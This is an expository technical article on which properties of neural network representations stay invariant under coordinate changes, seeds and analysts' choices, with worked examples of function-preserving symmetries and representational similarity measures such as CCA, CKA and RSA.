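# Which properties of neural network representations are invariant across models and observers

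## What can vary between two neural networks and two analysts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To turn an input into an output, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers study to find out what it learned in training. These numbers usually differ between two networks, even when the networks share a design, task and training set. Two people who examine the same network can also report different things about it. Some properties stay the same despite these differences. For example, two networks may differ in every number and still both place pictures of cats near pictures of dogs and far from pictures of lorries. Such a property is called an invariant, and the term has a definite meaning only when the differences it must survive are specified.

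### Layers, activations and training runs

A typical network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, writes the chain as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. Layer 1 takes the input, each later layer takes the output of the layer before it, and layer L produces the network's output.

A layer consists of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's representation of an input is the ordered list (vector) of its units' activations for that input. Stacking the vectors for n inputs gives a representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit.

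A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, the number of units in each layer, and the connections between units. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A training run starts from random weights and goes through the data in small batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the objective. The starting weights and the order of the data vary by chance, and both are determined by the seed, a number that initializes the random number generator.

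*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the seed by comparing ten training runs at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All runs used the same code, settings and source text. On multiple-choice science questions, finished runs of the same size agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So a new seed changes what the network does as well as the numbers inside it.

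### Why unit 7 has no counterpart fixed in advance

Suppose unit 7 in the third layer of an image classifier responds strongly to wheels. A second classifier, trained from a different random seed, also has a unit 7 in its third layer, but sharing an index doesn't mean the two units respond to the same thing.

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If units 7 and 12 swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order, so the output stays the same for every input. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

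*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) proves that, under ordinary conditions, training does not favor any ordering of a network's units within a layer. Suppose a network and a copy with its units reordered are trained on the same batches. At each step, the copy's weights receive the same corrections as the original's, in the new order, so the copy finishes as a reordered version of the original. The starting weights within a layer are independent draws from one distribution, so the reordered start is exactly as probable as the original one. Every ordering of the finished network therefore has the same probability. In a plot of 10,000 sets of trained output weights from a toy network with two hidden units (units between input and output), the main cluster appears twice, the second time as a mirror image. The proof extends to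 Adam, a widely used training algorithm, though probably not to training algorithms that are themselves learned.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue more broadly in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that a dimension of one network's hidden state has no counterpart in a second network, still less in a brain recording. An analyst can look for a match afterwards, and may find that unit 7 in one network behaves much like unit 31 in the other. That would be a discovery about the two networks that no one could have predicted from the label "7". The output layer is different, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. The task's labels fix the meaning of each output column, so the column for "cat" means cat in both classifiers.

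### Four inputs, two representations

A toy example shows most of what can go wrong in a comparison. Suppose a layer has two units and four inputs, a, b, c and d. Multiplying the second coordinate of its representation by 4 gives a second representation.

| Input | First representation | Second representation |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| b | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| c | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| d | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |

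In the first representation, a is at distance 1 from c, 2 from b and about 2.24 from d, so its nearest neighbour is c. In the second, its distance to c is 4 and its distance to b is still 2, so its nearest neighbour is b. The nearest neighbours of the other three inputs also change. No information is lost, because dividing the second unit's activations by 4 recovers the original values. The next layer would give the same output as before if its weights on that unit were a quarter as large.

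Trained networks behave in the same way. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible linear map to the hidden representations of a small handwritten-digit classifier and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same. Cain then compared each input's ten nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between vectors, before and after the change. The average overlap, defined as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, was 0.72. Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, which slightly overstates the change, since an overlap of 0.72 means that one or two of the ten neighbours were replaced on average.

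### Coordinates, networks and observers

A reader can't tell from the table how the second set of numbers came about, because at least three situations could produce identical figures. Somebody may have rewritten one network in other coordinates, the numbers may come from two networks with different seeds, or two analysts may have studied the same network and one of them rescaled the second unit's activations before measuring anything. The right conclusion to draw from the figures depends on which of these happened.

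Changing coordinates, like reordering units, changes how a network is described but not how it behaves. A property that differs between two such descriptions therefore cannot be a property of the function the network computes.

Two networks can differ in their seed, architecture, training data or objective. Their behaviour can then differ too, and the two layers being compared may have different numbers of units. A new seed also changes the coordinates, so two training runs can differ in both behaviour and coordinates. Anyone comparing them has to account for the change in coordinates before attributing the remaining differences to training.

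The analyst can also vary while the network stays the same. Analysts choose a measure, a set of inputs, a tool for extracting features and a protocol for using it. They make some choices before there is a matrix to measure, so no mathematical property of the measure can settle them. For example, Khaous and Wisniewski study how speech models represent vowels. To compute distances between vowels, they first have to decide which stretches of a recording count as instances of a vowel, and whether a diphthong (a glide from one vowel to another, as in "coin") is one category or two. Specialists disagree about such questions.

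### The definition of invariance

Let X be a representation matrix and G a class of changes that one can apply to it. A property T is invariant under G if

T(gX) = T(X) for every g in G.

T may be a number, such as the distance from a to b, or the answer to a question, such as which input lies nearest to a. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, uses the definition in this form for measurements on a language model, where X holds the representations of a passage and a second matrix A holds those of an answer. Both matrices come from the same layer, so the same change must apply to both. A score that compares two networks must meet a stricter requirement. Each network has its own arbitrary coordinates, so the score must stay the same when the two sets of coordinates change separately.

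Angles are not invariant under invertible linear maps, because an invariant property must stay the same "for every g". In the four-point example, the lines from a to b and from a to c meet at a right angle in both representations, but only because the stretch runs along one of those lines. A map that instead adds the second coordinate to the first, so that (x, y) becomes (x + y, y), moves c to (1, 1) and leaves b at (2, 0), which changes the angle to 45 degrees.

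The set of changes G is usually a group, which means that it contains the reverse of each change and the combination of any two. The orbit of a representation is everything that the changes in G can turn it into, and an invariant has a single value throughout each orbit. A larger G leaves fewer invariants because it merges small orbits into bigger ones, and fewer properties keep a single value across a bigger orbit.

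*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes three nested classes of changes. Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve all distances and angles. If uniform rescaling is also allowed, distances are no longer invariant, but angles and the order of distances still are. If every invertible linear map is allowed together with shifts, angles and nearest neighbours are no longer invariant either. Points on a line still stay on a line, and parallel lines stay parallel, so a, b, d and c are the corners of a parallelogram before and after the multiplication by 4, as they would be after any other change in this class. If G contains only the change that does nothing, every property is invariant, including the activation of unit 7. If G contains every one-to-one reassignment of points, the only invariant is that the four inputs have four different representations.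 Felix Klein classified geometries in this way in 1872, each by the changes under which its concepts keep their meaning.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued that similarity should be invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, which would limit G to these transformations. Earlier work had favoured all invertible linear maps, since a following layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching. They also noted that networks with different starting weights tend to agree on the directions in which their representations vary most, and that a measure that ignores stretching misses this agreement.

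Yao and colleagues add that a claim about the function a network computes must hold under every change that preserves the function, so G must include at least those changes. They accept that the geometry of one trained network's weights is a fact about that network, but argue that anyone making a more general claim must show that the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs. Any claim is invariant if G is small enough, so the strength of a claim depends on the largest class of changes under which it holds.

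One can prove invariance under every coordinate change g because these changes have a formula. No formula turns a run with one seed into a run with another, so researchers can only train more networks and compare them. Among their fifty runs, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both at the largest size, where the objective had suddenly risen sharply during training. Someone with three or four runs at that size could easily have missed them. Invariance across seeds is therefore an estimate, and its reliability depends on the number of runs. The same is true of invariance across analysts, where T itself is often what varies.

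### Equivariance, reproducibility and truth

A quantity F is equivariant if applying a transformation g to the representation X transforms F in the same way, so that F(gX) = gF(X). The average of the four points is equivariant but not invariant. It is (1, 0.5) in the first representation and (1, 2) in the second, and multiplying the second coordinate of the first average by 4 gives the second average. The statement that the average lies halfway between b and c is invariant, since it holds in both representations. More generally, Yao and colleagues ask for an equivariant procedure followed by an invariant claim about its output.

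Both words have another use in machine learning, where the input changes while the network and its coordinates stay fixed. For example, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measure whether a layer gives nearly the same activations when somebody shifts or rotates the input image. In comparisons between networks or analysts, the coordinates of such a layer are as arbitrary as any other layer's.

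A result can be reproducible, meaning that repeating the analysis gives the same result, without being invariant. Karasan tested a procedure that uses a language model's representations of a passage to classify whether the passage contains the evidence for an answer. The procedure relies on random shuffles of the data, and repeating it with new shuffles changed none of 1,200 decisions. Rewriting the model in other coordinates without changing its outputs altered a median of 26% of decisions across the settings tested.

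Neither property guarantees that a result is true. The claim "The four inputs lie on one straight line" is false of both representations in the table, and it is invariant because no invertible linear map can make it true. Khaous and Wisniewski give an example from measurement. They check speech models against the resonances of the vocal tract, which software estimates from the recordings. Splitting the data in half gives almost the same estimates twice, with a median reliability of 0.997. If the software made the same octave error throughout, both halves would contain it and the reliability would be just as high.

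*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a trained network's representation. The representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also recovers the hidden factors that produced the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. Ten runs could agree closely on a representation that still mixes position with colour.

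## Changes of coordinates that leave a network's behaviour the same

A change to one layer's coordinates leaves a network's behaviour the same if a second change, to the neighbouring weights, cancels it for every input. Whether such a second change exists depends mostly on what lies between the two sets of weights. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the activation function, the simple rule that each unit applies to its sum. Suppose that multiplying the sums by an invertible matrix A before σ has the same effect as multiplying the activations by a matrix B after it, so that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Now replace W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹. The network computes

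W₂B⁻¹ σ(AW₁x + Ab₁) + b₂ = W₂B⁻¹B σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x).

The hidden representation has changed from h to Bh, but the output has not changed. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries of this kind and derives many of them from this one pattern.

### Reordering and rescaling units

If A is a permutation matrix P, it reorders the units. Every unit applies the same σ to its own sum, so reordering before or after σ gives the same result, and B is also P. The swap of units 7 and 12 is one such reordering.

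Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. For any positive number s, max(0, sz) = s·max(0, z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit can have its own s. A negative factor doesn't work, because ReLU(−3) is 0 but −1 times ReLU(3) is −3. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random sets of positive factors to a small trained ReLU network. The outputs changed by about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

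*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows, for several activation functions, which linear changes to the input are equivalent to a linear change to the output. The table combines some of these results with the tanh case, which Zhao and colleagues cover.

| Activation function | Linear changes that pass through it |
|---|---|
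| None | Every invertible map |
| ReLU | Reordering units, rescaling each by a positive factor |
| tanh | Reordering units, flipping their signs |
| Sigmoid | Reordering units |

A general rotation mixes units, which changes which values ReLU sets to zero, so later weights can't undo the rotation for every input. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. Reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did.

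These lists are not always complete. For tanh networks, under known conditions, two networks that compute the same function can differ only by reorderings and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further symmetries. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit computing max(0, ax + b). Its output is always zero when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no positive rescaling turns one value of b into the other. A measurement that stays the same under all the standard changes could therefore still differ between two networks that compute the same function.

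### Invertible maps between two linear steps

When no activation function lies between a representation h and the next matrix W, we can replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ for any invertible matrix D. The result is unchanged because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. Cain used this change of coordinates in the digit experiment.

The argument covers what happens after h, but the network must also produce Dh in place of h. If h is the output of a ReLU, adjusting the earlier weights can do this only when D is a reordering with positive rescaling. For any other D, one has to insert an extra linear step, as Cain did, which preserves the function but adds a matrix to the architecture. Karasan avoids this problem by allowing only changes compatible with the architecture.

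Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, contain adjacent linear steps. In an attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, one matrix computes a "query" vector and another a "key" vector, and the head uses only their inner product. In the standard design, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves all the inner products unchanged. The coordinates inside a head are therefore almost completely arbitrary.

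### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

A transformer keeps one running vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. Many models first apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. That number is the vector's length up to a constant, so a rotation R doesn't affect it, and

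RMSNorm(Rx) = R · RMSNorm(x).

A general stretch fails here because it lengthens some vectors more than others.

Rotating a whole model by R takes two steps. The first, described in *QuaRot* (2024), moves RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the adjacent weights. The second multiplies the initial word vectors and every matrix that adds to the stream by R, and cancels R in every matrix that takes input from the stream. *ARO* (2026) emphasises that the same R must be used for all the layers, the initial vectors and the output matrix. Otherwise the layers would add vectors written in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a language model with 200 million weights in this way. Its prediction error changed far less than it varies between random seeds.

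Other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). The rotation must now leave that direction unchanged. With three coordinates, for instance, only rotations about the diagonal (1, 1, 1) qualify. However, subtracting the average is a linear map, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) moves it into the neighbouring weights, which leaves an RMSNorm model that permits every rotation. The admissible class thus depends on whether the network must be kept as built. Karasan keeps it as built and so uses the smaller class for LayerNorm.

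### The four points again

Suppose the next layer in the four-point example adds the two activations, so its weights are (1, 1). The outputs for a, b, c and d are 0, 2, 1 and 3. If the second coordinate is multiplied by 4, the weights (1, 1/4) give the same four outputs. For d, the output is 2 + 4/4 = 3.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a common measure of their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. Rescaling one unit by a positive factor, which any ReLU layer permits, lowers the cosine between b and d from 0.89 to 0.45 and raises the cosine between c and d from 0.45 to 0.89. So d is more similar to b in one network and to c in the other, even though the two networks behave identically. In Cain's trained networks, the average cosine changed by 0.13 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for small colour images. The overlap between lists of nearest neighbours was almost the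 same for both datasets, so even modest changes in angle can alter which vectors are nearest neighbours.

By contrast, rotating the first representation by 45 degrees keeps all the cosines the same but changes the next layer's weights to (0, 1.41). The second unit now determines the output by itself, which neither unit did before. The rotation also moves point c to (−0.71, 0.71). ReLU never outputs a negative number, so this rotation is not possible in a ReLU layer, although it would be in an RMSNorm residual stream.

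| Quantity | Reordering | Positive rescaling of units | Rotation | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit 7 | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Whether some unit is active only for wheels | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Cosine between two inputs | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Covariance spectrum | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Rank | Same | Same | Same | Same |
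| Linear decodability | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The covariance spectrum lists the variance of the data along each of its principal directions. These variances are 1 and 0.25 for the first representation and 4 and 1 for the second. Rank is the number of independent directions the vectors span, which is 2 for both.

A property is linearly decodable if some weighted sum of the activations gives its value. It remains so under every invertible linear map, because adjusting the weights can undo the map. But analysts often penalise large weights when they fit such a sum, and the penalty can favour one coordinate system over another. Here the squares of the weights add up to 2 before the stretch and 1.06 after it.

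### Parallel analysis

Karasan (August 2026) tests whether measurements are valid using the rule that a claim about a model's function must remain true under every change that preserves that function. Karasan shows that an established statistical method fails this test.

Column-permutation parallel analysis estimates how many principal components of a data matrix reflect real structure. It computes the covariance spectrum, then shuffles each column separately, which preserves each unit's values but destroys the correlations between units. Recomputing the spectrum over many shuffles gives a threshold for the largest variance, another for the second largest, and so on. The method counts components from the largest down and stops at the first one that doesn't exceed its threshold.

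A rotation preserves the observed spectrum but changes the thresholds, which depend on each unit's variance. Suppose a layer has two units, and all the variance, equal to 1, is in the first. Shuffling that column only reorders its values, so the threshold is also 1 and the method counts no components. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit has a variance of 1/2 and the two are perfectly correlated, so the largest variance along any direction is still 1. Shuffling now destroys the correlation, and with enough rows the threshold drops to a little over 1/2, so the method counts one component in the same data.

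Karasan proves that other methods share this problem. If a procedure builds its reference data from the observed matrix alone, keeps every unit's distribution of values exactly, and rotates along with the data, it can only reorder the rows, which leaves all the correlations in place. The proof requires the full set of rotations, so it applies to RMSNorm models. For LayerNorm, Karasan constructs a separate example in which the count changes from 0 to 1.

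Karasan tested five open language models with roughly 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights, four of them with RMSNorm. The questions came from three domains: company filings, scientific papers and sets of several documents. Each question had one passage with the evidence for its answer and one without. Karasan used parallel analysis to select a subspace from the passage's representations, then scored how much of the answer's representation lay in that subspace. A decision was made by comparing the score with a fixed threshold. Karasan applied five rotations to each model, which gave 25 rotated models and 75 combinations of model, domain and rotation. The rotated models produced the same text as the originals on the test prompts.

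The component count also changed for 79% of passages in the median combination. Most changes were small, with a median of 2 compared with a median original count of 39. The count tended to fall, probably because the chosen rotations spread variance evenly across units, so other rotations could give different rates.

The full procedure also divides each unit's activations by their standard deviation, which depends on the coordinates too. To isolate the effect of the thresholds, Karasan omitted this step and tested the four RMSNorm models with one rotation each. The rotations left the observed spectrum unchanged but altered 1,141 of 1,200 component counts. This shows that the thresholds alone can change the counts, but not how much of the 26% comes from the thresholds and how much from the standardisation.

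Making the score invariant to rotation did not noticeably reduce performance in this task. Karasan built two alternative scores from inner products between representations, and rotation does not change inner products. Their median performance at distinguishing the two kinds of passage was 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability that the model assigned to the answer did nearly as well, at 0.689.

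### When the axes are special

The criterion applies to claims about the function a network computes. An analyst may instead want to study a particular network in its own coordinates. Those coordinates can matter because some parts of a network or its training process act differently along the unit axes than along other directions. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

For ReLU, the clearest case, Godfrey and colleagues prove that the permitted linear changes are exactly those that map the positive unit axes onto each other. They also counted how many units in an image classifier matched a recognisable concept, and the count fell as they rotated the coordinates away from the units. Rotation did not reduce the count in two networks with no activation function at the same point, but those networks started with far fewer interpretable units, so the count had less room to fall.

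*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides more direct evidence by moving the special axes. Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using a version of tanh that acts along tilted axes instead of along the units. After training, the representations clustered around the tilted axes and showed no preference for the units. The measured layer had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights.

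The residual stream is more puzzling, since its architecture permits rotations. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained model and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm did not remove the extreme values.

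They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. The extremes appeared in the coordinates where the layers compute and disappeared from the stream. In a second model, where every connection had its own rotation, the extremes almost disappeared everywhere. Both models performed as well as the original, so the special axes seem to be a side effect of training. After other explanations were ruled out, the most likely cause was Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

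Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-weight language model with two optimizers. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value. With stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes, it stayed at about the normal value, but training took around 16 times as many steps to reach the same error.

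The coordinate axes Adam uses can affect what a network learns to compute. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but whose attention-head coordinates were rotated relative to each other. The pairs stayed equivalent up to rounding error under stochastic gradient descent, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the product of the query and key weights, which does not depend on a head's coordinates, differed by 56%. Networks related by a function-preserving change therefore behave the same while their weights are fixed, but further training can make them differ.

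### What the criterion still requires

The objection is right that individual coordinates can be worth studying. A few coordinates carry extreme values in the model that Elhage and colleagues trained but not in its rotated copy, although the two compute the same function. This pattern is a property of the trained weights and reflects how they came about. Kurtosis can detect it because kurtosis is not invariant under rotation.

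Even in a privileged basis, the numbering of the units is arbitrary, because training with Adam doesn't favour any ordering. The extreme values could as easily have appeared in other coordinates.

The objection also does not justify the use of parallel analysis that Karasan tested. The method can describe correlations between units in the coordinates that training produced, but rotating a language model's coordinates cannot change whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer.

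To make a claim about the function, an analyst can choose coordinates by a fixed rule before measuring. Terin rescales each ReLU unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, which brings all positively rescaled copies of a network to the same form. Cain discusses whitening, which gives the representation equal variance in every direction. In the four-point example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns both representations into the same square. Point a is then equally far from b and c, so the two representations no longer give it different nearest neighbours. But the division also removes any information in the relative sizes of the variances, which Kornblith and colleagues considered meaningful.

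Another option is to replace hidden activations with something that depends only on the function the network computes. Around almost any input x, a ReLU network computes a linear map plus a constant. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) arranges this local map in a table with one row per class, where the entries in each row add up to the network's score for that class. Two networks that compute the same function around x have the same table there, even if their depths and widths differ. Despite this invariance, the table was less useful than ordinary hidden activations for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. In Armenta's comparison, hidden activations performed better with five of six detectors and on all 16 types of attack.

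## Similarity measures and what each counts as the same

An analyst can also compare two representations with a score that doesn't depend on their arbitrary coordinates. At least two dozen such similarity measures exist, and they differ in which changes to a representation leave the score the same. Their scores range from 0 to 1 for the four-point pair, in which the second representation is the first with its second coordinate multiplied by 4.

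In the formulas below, X and Y are representation matrices for the same n inputs, after subtracting each column's average. Because of the subtraction, shifts never affect a score. For the four-point pair, it leaves these rows:

| Input | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | (−1, −0.5) | (−1, −2) |
| b | (1, −0.5) | (1, −2) |
| c | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, 2) |
| d | (1, 0.5) | (1, 2) |

Several measures need only products between columns. The matrix XᵀY has one entry for each pair of a unit in X and a unit in Y: multiply the two units' values for each input and add up the results. Here

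XᵀX = diag(4, 1), YᵀY = diag(4, 16), XᵀY = diag(4, 4),

where diag lists the diagonal entries and all other entries are zero.

### Measures that align one representation with the other

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until it has p pairs, where p is the number of units in the smaller layer. The usual score is the average of the correlations:

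CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p.

Applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the CCA score, because the weights can undo the map. In the example, each unit of Y is a multiple of the corresponding unit of X, so both correlations are 1 and the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Two variants give less weight to directions with little variance. SVCCA first keeps only the top principal directions, enough to account for a fixed share of the variance, often 99%. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant only to maps that don't change which directions it keeps. In the example, the horizontal direction has 80% of the variance in X and the vertical direction has 80% in Y. With a threshold of 75%, SVCCA would compare the horizontal direction of X with the vertical direction of Y, which are uncorrelated, so the score would drop from 1 to 0. PWCCA keeps every correlation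 but weights each one by how closely its weighted sum matches the individual units of X. These weights depend on the unit axes, so PWCCA isn't invariant even to rotations.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the one, R, that brings X closest to Y:

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values, which for the diagonal matrices above is the sum of the diagonal. The squared distance is 5 + 20 − 16 = 9. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives a similarity between 0 and 1 that uniform rescaling doesn't affect:

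Procrustes similarity = ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) = 8 / (√5 × √20) = 0.8.

### Measures that compare relations between inputs

The Gram matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product between the representations of every pair of inputs. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats two Gram matrices as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith and colleagues show that products between units give the same number:

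CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) = (4² + 4²) / (√(4² + 1²) × √(4² + 16²)) = 32/68 = 8/17 ≈ 0.47.

Rotating a representation doesn't change its Gram matrix, so CKA has the same invariance class as Procrustes similarity: rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling.

CCA and CKA are more closely related than their definitions suggest. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) write both as sums of squared overlaps between the principal directions of the two representations. The version of CCA that averages squared correlations weights every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two directions. CKA is low in the example because, although the directions match perfectly, the vertical one has the smaller variance in X and the larger variance in Y.

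Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two representations and correlates the two lists. It traditionally uses Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank and gives tied distances their average rank.

| Pairs | Distance in first | Rank | Distance in second | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
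| a–c and b–d | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| a–b and c–d | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| a–d and b–c | 2.24 | 5.5 | 4.47 | 5.5 |

Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 leaves −2, 0 and 2 in the first representation and 0, −2 and 2 in the second, each occurring twice. The products of the paired values add up to 8, and the squares add up to 16 in each representation, so the RSA score is 8/16 = 0.5. Any change that keeps the order of all the distances leaves this score the same.

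Other versions of RSA have other invariances. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance between two inputs as 1 minus the correlation of their activations across units. The paper describes RSA as invariant to rotations, but this version generally isn't, because the correlation subtracts each input's average over units. This removes the component along the all-ones direction, as LayerNorm does.

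The last two measures discard the sizes of distances altogether. Let N(i) be the set of the k inputs nearest to input i. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the average share of neighbours that the two representations have in common:

mKNN = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|.

No input in the four-point pair has the same nearest neighbour in both representations, so mKNN is 0 at k = 1. At k = 2 it is 1, because each input has the same two nearest neighbours in both representations (for a, these are b and c). An mKNN score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k.

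A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 lines of the smallest possible total length. Spanning-tree overlap is the fraction of lines that two trees have in common. The first tree consists of a–c, b–d and one of the two lines of length 2. The second consists of a–b, c–d and one of the two lines of length 4. The trees share two of their three lines however ties are broken, so the overlap is 0.67.

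If Y is instead a rotated copy of X, so that Y = XR for a rotation R, all six scores are 1. In this case XᵀY = diag(4, 1)R. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation doesn't change its singular values or the sum of its squared entries, so Procrustes similarity is 5/(√5 × √5) = 1 and CKA is 17/(√17 × √17) = 1. CCA's weights undo the rotation, and the other three measures depend only on distances, which the rotation doesn't change.

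| Measure | Stretched copy | Rotated copy | Changes that never affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | Invertible linear maps, shifts |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.8 | 1 | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, shifts |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 1 | Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, shifts |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.5 | 1 | Any that keep the order of all distances |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 0.67 | 1 | Any that keep the order of all distances |
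| mKNN, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | Any that keep each input's nearest neighbour |

### The case against invariance to every invertible map

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a measure with CCA's invariance cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose two uncentred representations X and Y have rank n, meaning that the vectors for the n inputs are linearly independent. If we add rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, do the same for Y, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′, then XA = Y. Because A is invertible, the measure must give X and Y the same score against any third representation.

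Centring makes the problem occur with one fewer unit. Suppose a layer with three units represents four inputs as points that don't all lie in one plane. After centring, weighted sums of the units can produce any list of four numbers that adds up to zero. Any two such representations therefore have a CCA of 1, even if two inputs are close together in one and far apart in the other. Using many more inputs than units avoids this, but some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has examples.

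Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers from different seeds and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% for average CCA. CKA had no such consistent advantage in transformers trained to translate English into German. For representations taken just after layer normalization, linear CKA identified the correct layer 78.6% of the time and the squared version of CCA 87.8%. After the network's next step, which multiplies each unit by its own learned factor, CKA's accuracy rose to 95.6%, while CCA's stayed at 87.8% because CCA is invariant to this rescaling. The theorem is a firm reason not to use CCA on wide layers with few inputs, but the experiments don't show that CKA is better everywhere.

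Widening the class of transformations a measure ignores makes it even less informative. Mutual information is invariant to every invertible map, including nonlinear ones, so it has the same value for any two layers of a network whose layers are all invertible.

### Scores that behave like distances

Sorting many networks into groups requires scores that are consistent with one another. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues for a true metric. The distance must be zero exactly when two representations are equivalent, it must be the same in both directions, and it must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third representation is never shorter than going directly. Linear regression is not symmetric, because predicting X from Y generally gives a different score than predicting Y from X. CCA,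 RSA and CKA violate the triangle inequality.

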